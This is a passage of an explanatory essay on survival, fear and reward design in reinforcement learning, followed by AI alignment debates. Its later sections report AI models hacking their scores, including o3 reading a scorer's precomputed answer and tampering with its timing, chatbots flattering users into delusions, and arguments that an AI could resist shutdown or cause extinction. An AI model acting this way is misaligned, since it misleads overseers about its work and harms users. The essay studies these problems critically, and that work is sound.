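Suppose an artificial agent gets a reward of +1 at every step while it keeps running. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent continues. The programmer then subtracts 2 from every reward. Each step now brings −1, so continuing forever is worth −10, while stopping is still worth 0. The agent now does best by stopping, although nothing in its world has changed.

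In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would take 20 from every plan, so the best plan would stay the best. Adding 5 to every reward likewise made no difference to Schubert's robot, because it always lived for exactly ten steps. Adding or subtracting a constant matters when an agent's choices affect how many steps it gets.

The programmer can prevent the reversal by treating the end as a situation that lasts forever and has its own reward, and subtracting 2 from that reward too.

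| | Continuing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rewards** | 10 | 0 |
| **2 subtracted only while the agent runs** | −10 | 0 |
| **2 subtracted at every step, before and after the end** | −10 | −20 |

Researchers can cause the reversal by accident. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to walk along a simulated pavement, where stepping into the road ended the episode. Some agents received a penalty that grew when their view resembled stored pictures of danger. It never fell quite to zero, so it applied at every step. These agents lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for agents without the penalty.

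Adding a constant to every reward can also make an agent safer. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) give each action a probability of continuing, which falls when the agent breaks a limit, such as a maximum force on a joint. They prove that the constant adds a term proportional to the agent's probability of survival, so safer plans gain more. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the total by 10 for a plan with no risk of ending, but by only about 6.6 for a plan with a 5 per cent risk at every step.

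Milosevic and colleagues used this in a simulated human body with 90 muscles. They set its reward to 1 minus the effort of moving, using the 1 to encourage the body to stay within its limits. Its gait was closest to natural after 21 million training steps, while an earlier method needed 90 million to reach a similar standard. "Survival" here is only a way of calculating the reward, since the body does not die when it breaks a limit.

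An agent may also become cautious simply because its rewards can end. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent permanently stops collecting rewards if its budget reaches zero. Suppose a safe option pays 0.2 per step, which is worth 2 in total at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The agent can first make one bet, with an equal chance of winning 3 or losing 2. If it has plenty in its budget, betting once and then playing safe is worth 2.3, so it should bet. If its budget is only 2, losing the bet ends its rewards. Betting is then worth only 1.4, so it should refuse.

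### An ideal learner that grows too confident

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves related results about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a very general learner.

The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3 per cent chance of dying at that step. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if its designers never represented death.

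The range of rewards therefore determines whether the agent tries to keep running. Martin and colleagues prove this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and some other action promises a positive total, it avoids any action that is certain to end it. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action when it can. They suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard, building an agent that shuts itself down once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, but acknowledge that such an agent would pose its own risks. These results apply to programs that maximise a single total, not to how people think about death.

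AIXI itself has to learn what its environment is like, which creates a different problem. Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. The two worlds look the same as long as the agent lives. Surviving a step is certain in the safe world and 90 per cent likely in the dangerous one, so each step it survives makes the safe world seem more likely. The agent gives the dangerous world a probability of 26 per cent after 10 steps and about 1 per cent after 44, but if the world is dangerous, the next step still carries a 10 per cent chance of death.

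The agent reasons correctly from what it has seen, but the only strong evidence for the dangerous world would be its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero the longer it lives, whatever the true risk.

This confidence applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it always stays away from a cliff edge, it gets no evidence that stepping over would be safe, and may go on believing that the fall would kill it. It has to take risks and survive them to become sure that it can't die.

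### Inherited fear

An animal can be born expecting some things to be more dangerous than others. A coral snake's bite can kill a bird, so a bird that had to learn about coral snakes by attacking them might die on its first try. In 1975 the zoologist Susan Smith reported an experiment with hand-reared turquoise-browed motmots, birds that hunt small reptiles. The birds readily pecked at a wooden model with green and blue rings, and at one with lengthwise yellow and red stripes. They avoided a model with yellow and red rings, which resembled a coral snake.

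These birds had no experience of snakes, so they must have inherited the aversion. It probably evolved because, over many generations, birds that attacked such patterns left fewer descendants. Like other inherited signals, it works only for a danger that recurs, and the birds may also avoid harmless snakes with similar rings.

### Near misses and other animals' fear

An animal can also learn from dangers that injure more often than they kill. A goat that slips on a steep rock and bruises its leg may avoid the rock afterwards because of the pain, and so avoid a fall that would kill it. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes notice a close call, but they doubt that it could observe exactly how likely the catastrophe was.

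People can draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported that people who knew an earlier risk had turned out well by luck were more willing to take a similar risk than people who didn't know about it. Like AIXI, the people who knew treated survival as evidence of safety, although in their case they could have noticed how close the escape had been.

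An agent can also learn about a danger by watching others, without having a near miss itself. In 1984 Susan Mineka and colleagues studied six young rhesus monkeys whose parents had grown up in the wild and feared snakes. The young monkeys had not picked up the fear from living with their parents, because there had been no snakes around. They then briefly watched their parents react to real, model and toy snakes. Five of the six became intensely afraid of snakes, and the fear had not clearly weakened three months later.

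The young monkeys learned the fear without being bitten, and the experiment is good evidence that a monkey can acquire a lasting fear from another monkey's behaviour alone. Six animals are too few to show how often such learning succeeds, and the experiment did not test whether the fear would have kept them alive.

Monkeys learn some fears from each other more easily than others. In 1989 Michael Cook and Mineka edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake tape came to fear toy snakes, but those that watched the flower tape did not come to fear flowers. Monkeys may therefore inherit a readiness to fear snakes that develops into fear when they see another monkey afraid of one.

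This readiness may prevent some false alarms, but other animals pass them on. In 1978 Eberhard Curio and colleagues showed a blackbird a harmless honeyeater while another blackbird mobbed an owl that the first could not see. The first bird learned to mob the honeyeater. Other blackbirds then learned to do the same from one another, along a chain of six birds.

### How doctors learned that high blood pressure kills

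Researchers learned that high blood pressure is dangerous by measuring many people's blood pressure, keeping the records and finding out later who had died. Watching others would not have taught anyone this, because the people around a patient see nothing to fear and no one can tell from a single stroke what caused it.

Life insurance companies had a financial reason to predict deaths. In the early twentieth century, American insurers began measuring applicants' blood pressure and found that customers with higher readings tended to die sooner. In 1948 researchers began a more detailed study of 5,209 men and women in Framingham, Massachusetts, examining them every two years and recording who developed heart disease or had a stroke. Both were more common in people whose blood pressure had been high beforehand.

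These records could predict deaths, but they could not show that lowering blood pressure would prevent any. Some doctors suspected that high pressure helped push blood through narrowed arteries, in which case lowering it might do harm. Something else, such as kidney disease, might have caused both the high pressure and the deaths.

In their first trial, published in 1967, researchers at the US Veterans Administration randomly assigned 143 men with very high blood pressure to receive either drugs or a dummy pill, so that the two groups would be alike apart from the drugs. Twenty-seven men on the dummy pill developed severe complications, compared with two on the drugs. Four men died, all on the dummy pill.

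A second trial, published in 1970, included 380 men with lower but still raised blood pressure. In the untreated group, 19 men died of causes related to high blood pressure or diseased arteries, compared with 8 in the treated group. Both trials included only men, so doctors needed further trials to learn how much women would benefit.

When the benefit is smaller, researchers need to study many more people to detect it. The British Medical Research Council's trial, reported in 1985, enrolled 17,354 people with mildly raised blood pressure. There were 60 strokes in the treated group and 109 in the untreated group, or about one stroke prevented for every 850 people treated for a year. Deaths from all causes were almost equal, with 248 in the treated group and 253 in the untreated group.

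A patient with mildly raised pressure would therefore have to take the tablets for about 850 years, on average, to avoid one stroke. Nobody could discover this benefit from their own experience. An individual patient also cannot learn from the trial whether they would have had a stroke.

### A reward made from the chance of survival

An artificial agent could use survival probabilities of this kind directly. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, builds a reward function from them. If *pₜ* is the probability of surviving step *t*, the probability of surviving all of the first *T* steps is a product:

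*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ, with the last factor at *t* = *T*.

Reinforcement learners add up rewards rather than multiplying them. Logarithms solve this because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Yoshida therefore sets the reward to

*rₜ* = log *pₜ*.

Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of survival on each of two days, and another has a 100 per cent chance on the first day and 80 per cent on the second. The first plan is slightly safer, with an overall chance of 81 per cent against 80. Adding the probabilities gives 1.8 for both plans, but adding their natural logarithms gives −0.211 for the first and −0.223 for the second, which correctly ranks the first plan higher.

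A perfectly safe step has a reward of 0, and every other step has a negative one. Negative rewards made stopping attractive in the earlier example, but in Yoshida's derivation the sum of rewards continues to a fixed last step whether or not the agent has died, so the agent can't avoid negative rewards by dying early. Very dangerous steps also carry heavy penalties. A step with a 1 per cent chance of survival has a reward of −4.6, about the same as the total for 458 steps with a 99 per cent chance.

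The reward can still favour the wrong plan when luck is involved. Suppose one plan always gives a 72 per cent chance of survival, and another gives either 99 or 50 per cent depending on a coin toss, for an average of 74.5 per cent. The second plan is safer overall, but an agent with this reward would choose the first because the average logarithm of its survival probability is higher, at −0.33 compared with −0.35. Yoshida proves only that the summed reward sets a lower limit on the logarithm of the true survival probability, so an agent that raises the sum raises that limit.

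Yoshida tested the reward on a 3 by 3 grid containing food and poison. The agent's battery lost one unit at every step and gained five with each meal. At battery level *E*, the probability of surviving the step was

exp[−(*E* − 60)²/1000],

and eating poison halved it. The logarithm turns this formula into −(*E* − 60)²/1000, a penalty for distance from a set point of 60. Keramati and Gutkin's theory also bases reward on distance from set points, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such rewards let biological agents learn complex survival strategies. Yoshida's reward adds a reason for the location of the set point, which is where the risk of death is lowest.

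An agent that acted at random typically survived no more than 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60 and typically ate no poison. It still learned by dying, since every death started a new episode and training ran for thousands of episodes.

Unlike AIXI, though, this agent could also learn from the risks it survived. If it ate poison and lived, it still received a reward of about −0.69, the logarithm of one half, because its reward depended on the probability of death rather than on whether it died. A real-world agent would need to be given that probability. Yoshida suggests that evolution may have done this for animals.

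### Intrinsic fear

An agent that doesn't know the probability of death can try to estimate it from past catastrophes. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) observed that agents with neural networks can forget such catastrophes. In one of their tests, an agent walks on a hill and gets more reward the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. It soon learns to stay back from the edge. Its recent experience then contains no falls, so its network gradually stops predicting them, and the agent walks off the edge again.

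A large penalty for falling does not solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the fall. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that a situation will soon lead to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, they stored the last few situations before it as examples of danger and the earlier ones as examples of safety. They always trained the fear model on equal numbers of each, so examples of danger never became rare. The agent's learning target then became

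reward + best later value − λ × (estimated danger),

where λ determines how much the fear counts.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. The results were more mixed in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives than ordinary agents. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they learned to cross, while ordinary agents scored nothing in the available time. In *Seaquest*, they scored higher but died about as often as ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suggest that, for these agents, the extra points may have outweighed the lost lives.

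How early the warning comes also matters. When Lipton and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, some fear models warned them only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Agents did better when the model began to signal mild danger sooner.

Unlike the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, the fear penalty does not cancel out, so it can change which plan is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best plan spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the agent loses no more than λε of average reward per step. If ε is 1 per cent, this limit is only 0.005 with λ at 0.5, the value they used for the Atari games, but 0.4 with λ at 40, as on the hill. The guarantee is therefore weak when λ is large, and also when a task requires working close to danger, such as cleaning the windows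 of a tall building.

In *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moazami and Doerschuk (2020) replaced the model of reward with a model of danger. After a failure, the last situation gets a danger score of 1, and earlier situations get lower scores the further they are from the failure. The agent predicts where each action would lead and picks the least dangerous result. It learned to balance the pole with fewer steps of practice than several standard methods. But they tested it only on this task, where staying upright is the whole aim, whereas an animal that only avoided danger might never leave its burrow to eat.

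*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a newer method that stores unsafe situations and adds a penalty to new ones that resemble them. The agent still has to get into some unsafe situations first.

Sanchez and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the agent examples, much as a parent might warn a child. They supplied 38 short image sequences that showed an approach to the road and 38 that did not. The agent received a penalty when its last few views looked enough like the dangerous sequences. The table gives averages over five runs, with episodes limited to 150 steps.

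| Agent | Steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear learned from single pictures | 61 |
| Fear learned from sequences, easily triggered | 129 |
| Fear learned from sequences, moderately easily triggered | 135 |
| Fear learned from sequences, hard to trigger | 108 |

Two of the three agents that learned from sequences lasted longer than the agent without fear, but all three rarely reached the goal. Their average reward from the task was at most 0.001, while methods that started from a known good solution had achieved about 0.77. Sanchez and colleagues compare the most easily frightened agents to people with anxiety disorders, who may treat harmless features of a situation as signs of danger.

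### Asking for help

An agent might do better to ask for help when needed than to rely on a fixed set of warnings. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Like Yoshida, they multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They then compare the agent's overall chance with the mentor's.

In ordinary learning problems, an agent does well if its average error per step shrinks towards zero, but this is not enough when mistakes can be fatal. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is right 99 per cent of the time, but if each mistake has a 5 per cent chance of killing it, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving them all.

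Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a world without catastrophes, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. It asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before.

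This result assumes that an action safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The assumption would fail if the agent couldn't tell a deadly mushroom from a safe one. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines fear with asking for help. A simulated car predicts what will happen over the next few steps. Its "fear" is a weighted average of the predicted risk of an accident and the uncertainty of the prediction. If fear rises above a threshold, an expert takes over, and the car later learns from what the expert did. The threshold falls when the car's recent predictions have been poor, so it hands over sooner in unfamiliar traffic. Unlike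 the bird in the three corridors, which was attracted to novelty, the car becomes more cautious when a situation is new.

They tested the cars, without the expert, in 100 scenarios based on recorded traffic and in versions of those scenarios where other vehicles drove more dangerously. The table compares their method with a standard learner.

| | Standard learner | Fear and expert help |
|---|---|---|
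| **Collisions, normal traffic** | 21.2% | 8.8% |
| **Collisions, dangerous traffic** | 43.8% | 13.2% |
| **Reached the goal, dangerous traffic** | 46.8% | 79.6% |
| **Average speed, dangerous traffic** | 8.4 m/s | 7.9 m/s |

The cars became much safer and drove only slightly slower. But the expert in these tests was another program that had learned by ordinary trial and error in simulation, so the cars learned partly from the expert's simulated crashes. A collision rate of 13 per cent would be far too high for a real road, though these scenarios were designed to be dangerous.

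Robots can also learn to avoid fatal failures by simulating them. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter that learns from futures generated by a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after each action. The filter estimates how close the robot is to the point where failure becomes unavoidable, and steers the robot away from it. A user can also show the filter an image of a new situation to avoid.

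Such a filter can fail when its world model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass will stay upright, the filter may allow the push that knocks it over. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. When the errors are large, the filter bases its decision on the worst case in a wider range of possible situations.

Extra caution can also block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines world models that compress camera images so much that a safe situation and an unsafe one look the same. The safety filter must then treat both situations alike, so it cannot refuse the unsafe action without refusing the safe one.

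## AI systems trained on a reward that stands in for another aim

A safety filter can protect a robot only from outcomes that somebody has marked as failures. A reward function likewise depends on somebody's idea of success, which engineers can rarely measure directly. So they substitute a user's rating for real help, or a test score for a working program, much as sweetness stands in for food energy.

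Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, see this comparison as a warning. Selection favoured fitness but produced animals that pursue other things, so training an AI system on a reward may produce one with aims its designers did not choose.

### From fitness to red doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provided much of the vocabulary for this argument. Training gradually adjusts a neural network's weights to raise its score. The finished network may just react to its inputs, or it may compare plans and choose the one that ranks highest on some criterion of its own. Because training evaluates only the network's results, this criterion can differ from the score.

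Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of such a split. Evolution selected brains for fitness, but people make plans to get food, find company and avoid pain, and some decide not to have children. Their explanation, which is close to Samuelson and Swinkels's, is that these narrower aims save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

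The same split could arise in a machine. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would behave identically in those mazes, so the training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of a door.

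Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, though they also regard it as an existence proof to some extent. That is fair, but an existence proof shows only that something can happen, not how often.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its current form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses the example of squirrels, which hide nuts without understanding winter. Their ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could plan for one, so a compulsion to hide nuts spread instead. Such instincts can be crude. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

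Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training strengthens whatever improves the score soonest. For example, people often approved of flattering answers, and some chatbots came to flatter users even when this reinforced the users' delusions. The training data was equally consistent with the aim of helping the user and the aim of getting the user to say that the answer helped. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a far more capable system to pursue aims that look pointless to us and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

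The flattery is good evidence that training can instil a tendency nobody asked for. The prediction of extinction also requires other premises, such as that engineers would not notice and correct the strange aims in time. Evolution provides little evidence about whether they would, because nobody was monitoring our ancestors and adjusting the selection when they developed a sweet tooth.

### Two places where the aim can get lost

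A reward may not match the designer's aim, and a system trained on that reward may learn to pursue something other than the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the reward to the aim *outer alignment*, and the task of matching what the system pursues to the reward *inner alignment*.

Suppose a designer wants a clean floor and rewards a robot for every gram of dust it collects. The robot can earn a high reward while the floor stays dirty by tipping out its dust and collecting it again. This is the first gap, and the designer can close it only by changing the reward. The agent in the maze shows the second gap. The designer correctly rewarded it for reaching doors, but it learned to look for red. Closing this gap takes different training, such as mazes with doors of many colours.

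The reward can help tell the gaps apart. If the system earns a high reward while doing something the designer dislikes, the reward is wrong. If the system competently does something that earns little, it has probably learned to pursue something else. The test is less reliable for a clumsy system, which may earn little because it fails at what it is trying to do.

Animals have both gaps too. The gap between fitness and innate reward corresponds to the designer's first problem. A rat that keeps choosing saccharin shows this gap, because it faithfully pursues an innate reward that, in this case, doesn't serve its fitness. The second gap, between innate reward and what the animal pursues, appears when someone refuses heroin while expecting it to feel wonderful, because they are not simply pursuing innate reward. People who argue from evolution usually compare fitness directly with what people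 want. That comparison combines the two gaps, so they can't tell from it how large either one is.

### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime?

Several critics reply that the argument compares AI training with the wrong part of biology. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes first describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Its outer algorithm, the learning rule, edits an inner algorithm that turns the screen image into moves. Evolution is likewise an outer algorithm and the brain an inner one, but the brain also learns. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithms for artificial general intelligence themselves, as they usually have, rather than find them by automated search. Training would then resemble learning within a lifetime, with engineers rather than evolution producing the algorithm that learns.

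Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, like the human jump from slow genetic change to fast cultural change. Pope replies that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. Brains did vastly more learning than genes did, but nearly all of it was lost when each brain died, until people began passing on a useful amount of knowledge. AI companies already put most of their computing into training one large model, and they keep the result. Pope's argument is about abilities, so it affects the argument about aims only indirectly, by giving a reason to doubt that AI will develop as humans did.

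If Byrnes is right, engineers have an advantage that the evolution story leaves out, because they write the reward themselves and can quickly rewrite it, whereas selection takes many generations to change a taste. But the second gap remains, because a lifetime of learning does not reliably produce a creature that pursues only its innate reward.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) focuses on this second gap. In common training methods, the training program uses a number, the reward, to adjust the network after it has acted, and the network need not receive that number as an input. Rewarding an agent for collecting coins strengthens whatever computation led it to the coins, which might be a tendency to approach coins or just to run to the right. Turner therefore objects to the assumption that a trained agent will want reward itself and try to seize control of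 it.

This is a sound objection to treating the reward function as a description of what the agent wants. It is less reassuring about what the agent will want instead, since the designer did not intend a tendency to run to the right either. It also doesn't rule out a system that learns to pursue its score. Modern language models have been trained on text about scoring programs, and further training could strengthen a tendency to look for them.

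In another reply, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and was never a fixed target. An engineer who trains a network to classify pictures applies the same test throughout, so the network should be much more likely to do what the engineer selected it for. This contrast with evolution is clearest for narrow tasks. A chatbot's training target is less constant because it combines many raters' opinions with scores on many kinds of problem.

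Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that selection had to describe a whole brain in about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive. This limit favours simple solutions, and making people who really were friendly may have been simpler than giving them complete instructions for when to fake it. Training adjusts billions of weights directly, so it has room for very many separate patterns and less need for a simple solution such as real friendliness.

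The small genome also limited our ancestors in a way that may not apply to AI. As Hubinger and colleagues note, early humans could not have discovered DNA from anything they saw or felt, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it can represent its designers' aim far better than our ancestors could represent fitness. But it could represent that aim without pursuing it, just as a nutritionist can know which foods are healthy and still eat others.

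*The Evolution Argument Sucks* proposes setting the evolution analogy aside, because researchers can now train AI systems in different ways and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations. It argues that even poor evidence of this kind is better than an inference from our ancestors. This seems right for present systems. The analogy may still be somewhat useful for systems that nobody can test yet, but nobody can check whether it holds for them.

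### Selected for usefulness

Heylighen also reasons from evolution, but sees nothing in the way AI systems are selected that would create a desire to dominate anyone. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself, and those that failed to do so left no descendants, so the survivors inherited a drive to maintain themselves and compete for resources. An AI system produces answers for other people, and customers and training both favour useful systems. If the electricity fails, the system stops computing and does nothing to restore the power, because the data centre's staff do that work.

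He expects such selection to produce servility instead, and gives the same example as Yudkowsky and Soares, a chatbot that flatters a user into psychosis. The two accounts are compatible, because a system that submits to its users' wishes does not seek power but has still learned to pursue approval when its designers wanted it to help.

A system could also resist being switched off without any inherited drive to survive, as a means to finishing its task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Heylighen rejects the general theory behind this remark, arguing that no real computer could search through enough possible futures to work out what best serves a goal. That may be true of finding the best plan in an open world, but a planner needs to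 look only one step ahead to predict that it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

### A model that interfered with the clock

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its reward through a loophole. In a 2016 case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Social science has a similar idea called Campbell's law, named after the Donald Campbell who described vicarious selectors. It holds that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. For example, when schools depend on exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam and neglect their understanding of the subject.

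In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that a more capable system, OpenAI's model o3, had hacked its score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of difficult AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, the figure was 8 in 1,087, or 0.7 per cent. In one research task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with how that program measured time.

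METR thought the rates differed so much because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked, the model could also say that such methods were not what the user intended. So it pursued the score in these attempts even though it could represent the user's aim.

These figures come from tests rather than training, and they include only the hacks that METR found. They also describe a 2025 model, so they aren't a reliable estimate of the rate in systems of late 2026. They do show the first gap, since a short measured time did not mean the program was fast. They are weaker evidence about the second, because a model that had learned to seek high scores everywhere might behave this way, but so might one that had learned a few coding tricks and used them when it saw a chance.

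### Changing the reward after seeing the results

The most direct way to correct a reward is to watch the behavior it produces. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how engineers did this for the racing game *Gran Turismo*. They first rewarded a simulated driver for its progress around the track. The driver learned to stay behind fast opponents, where it could collect its reward without risking a collision. The engineers then added a reward for passing other cars, and the driver learned to overtake.

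OpenAI's team did something similar for *Dota 2*, a game between two teams of five. Experts on the game chose which events to reward and how much weight to give each, then adjusted the weights a few times later. The team also trained an agent with rewards only for wins and penalties only for losses. It learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through. As with the optimal reward function, the agent learned better from a reward that differed from the final aim.

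A program can also adjust the rewards. In 2019 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional maze. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. The training program copied settings, including these rewards, from agents that won more often to agents that won less often, making small changes each time.

In all these cases, the correction comes from an outer measure of success, and the method can be no better than that measure. Winning is a good measure because it is what the designers wanted. Even so, Mathewson notes that programmers had to choose a precise scoring rule for the board game Go, because human rules leave a few rare endings unclear. Outside games, the outer measure is usually another proxy. If an automated search adjusted a chatbot's rewards to get the highest user ratings, it could find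 rewards that teach flattery, and a more thorough search would find them more reliably. Engineers who judge the behaviour themselves can reject flattery when they see it, but they see only the situations they thought to test.

### Reading the reward as evidence

Designers can't watch how a robot behaves in situations nobody foresaw. To address this, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. This evidence is good for the situations the designer had in mind and poor for others.

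They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the training situation. Formally, the probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β is larger for more careful designers. The robot applies Bayes' rule to this formula, which means that it starts with several possible aims and gives more weight to those that make the stated reward likely.

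Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target worth 10. The training map has only dirt and grass. One route crosses four squares of dirt, and the other crosses three squares of grass. The designer sets the reward at −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass, so the dirt route earns 6 and the grass route 4. The designer never thought about lava, so its reward defaults to 0.

Suppose the robot considers four possible aims, equally likely at first, with β = 1. Three match the stated reward for dirt and grass but give lava a reward of 0, −20 and +20 respectively. The fourth swaps the rewards for dirt and grass. On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut across two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across six squares of dirt.

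| Possible aim | Probability given the stated reward | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless (0) | 33.1% | 8 | 4 |
| Lava is terrible (−20) | 33.1% | −12 | 4 |
| Lava is wonderful (+20) | 33.1% | 28 | 4 |
| Grass is better than dirt, lava is harmless | 0.7% | 6 | −2 |

The stated reward sends the robot down the dirt route, which would have made a designer with the fourth aim unhappy, so the robot nearly rules that aim out. The other three aims lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the robot can't use the stated reward to tell them apart, even though that reward includes a 0 for lava.

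A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, because the shortcut scores 8 and the detour scores 4. It would also take the shortcut if it averaged over the possible aims, since the terrible and wonderful cases cancel and leave the shortcut at about 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −12 for the shortcut and −2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Unlike the agents with intrinsic fear, it avoids the lava without any record of an earlier catastrophe.

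They tested the method in simulated worlds of this kind, in which 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. This also held in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The method did worse when the designer's software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the software could classify lava as the target before the robot began to reason about rewards.

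In another test, two sensors agreed about every square during training but later disagreed about lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. This is a small model of reward hacking, in which two measures that used to agree stop agreeing and the agent has to decide which one matters.

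The correction depends on the robot's beliefs about its training situation and on its list of possible aims, and both can be wrong. If the designer had tested the robot near lava but the robot believed otherwise, it would ignore a deliberate instruction. If the list leaves out the true aim, the robot cannot infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. The rewards it considers are weighted sums of those amounts, and probably none of them matches what the designer wants.

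Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so it would have driven around a pot of gold too. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) therefore lets the robot ask the designer questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) applies the idea to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, where a better genie would have asked whether he meant his food as well.

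### Mistaking a promising state for a good one

Designers can also avoid writing a reward at all and let a program learn one from people's choices. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The program assumes that each clip has a total reward, and that the person picks the first clip with probability

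1/(1 + exp[−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)]),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two totals. Equal clips give 50 per cent, and a clip that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. The program adjusts its estimate of the reward in each state until these probabilities fit the choices, and then trains an agent on the result.

The formula doesn't account for people looking ahead when they compare clips. A chess player who cares only about winning may prefer the clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because it makes a win more likely. The program therefore has to treat capturing queens as good in itself, which, in the terms used earlier, mistakes value for reward.

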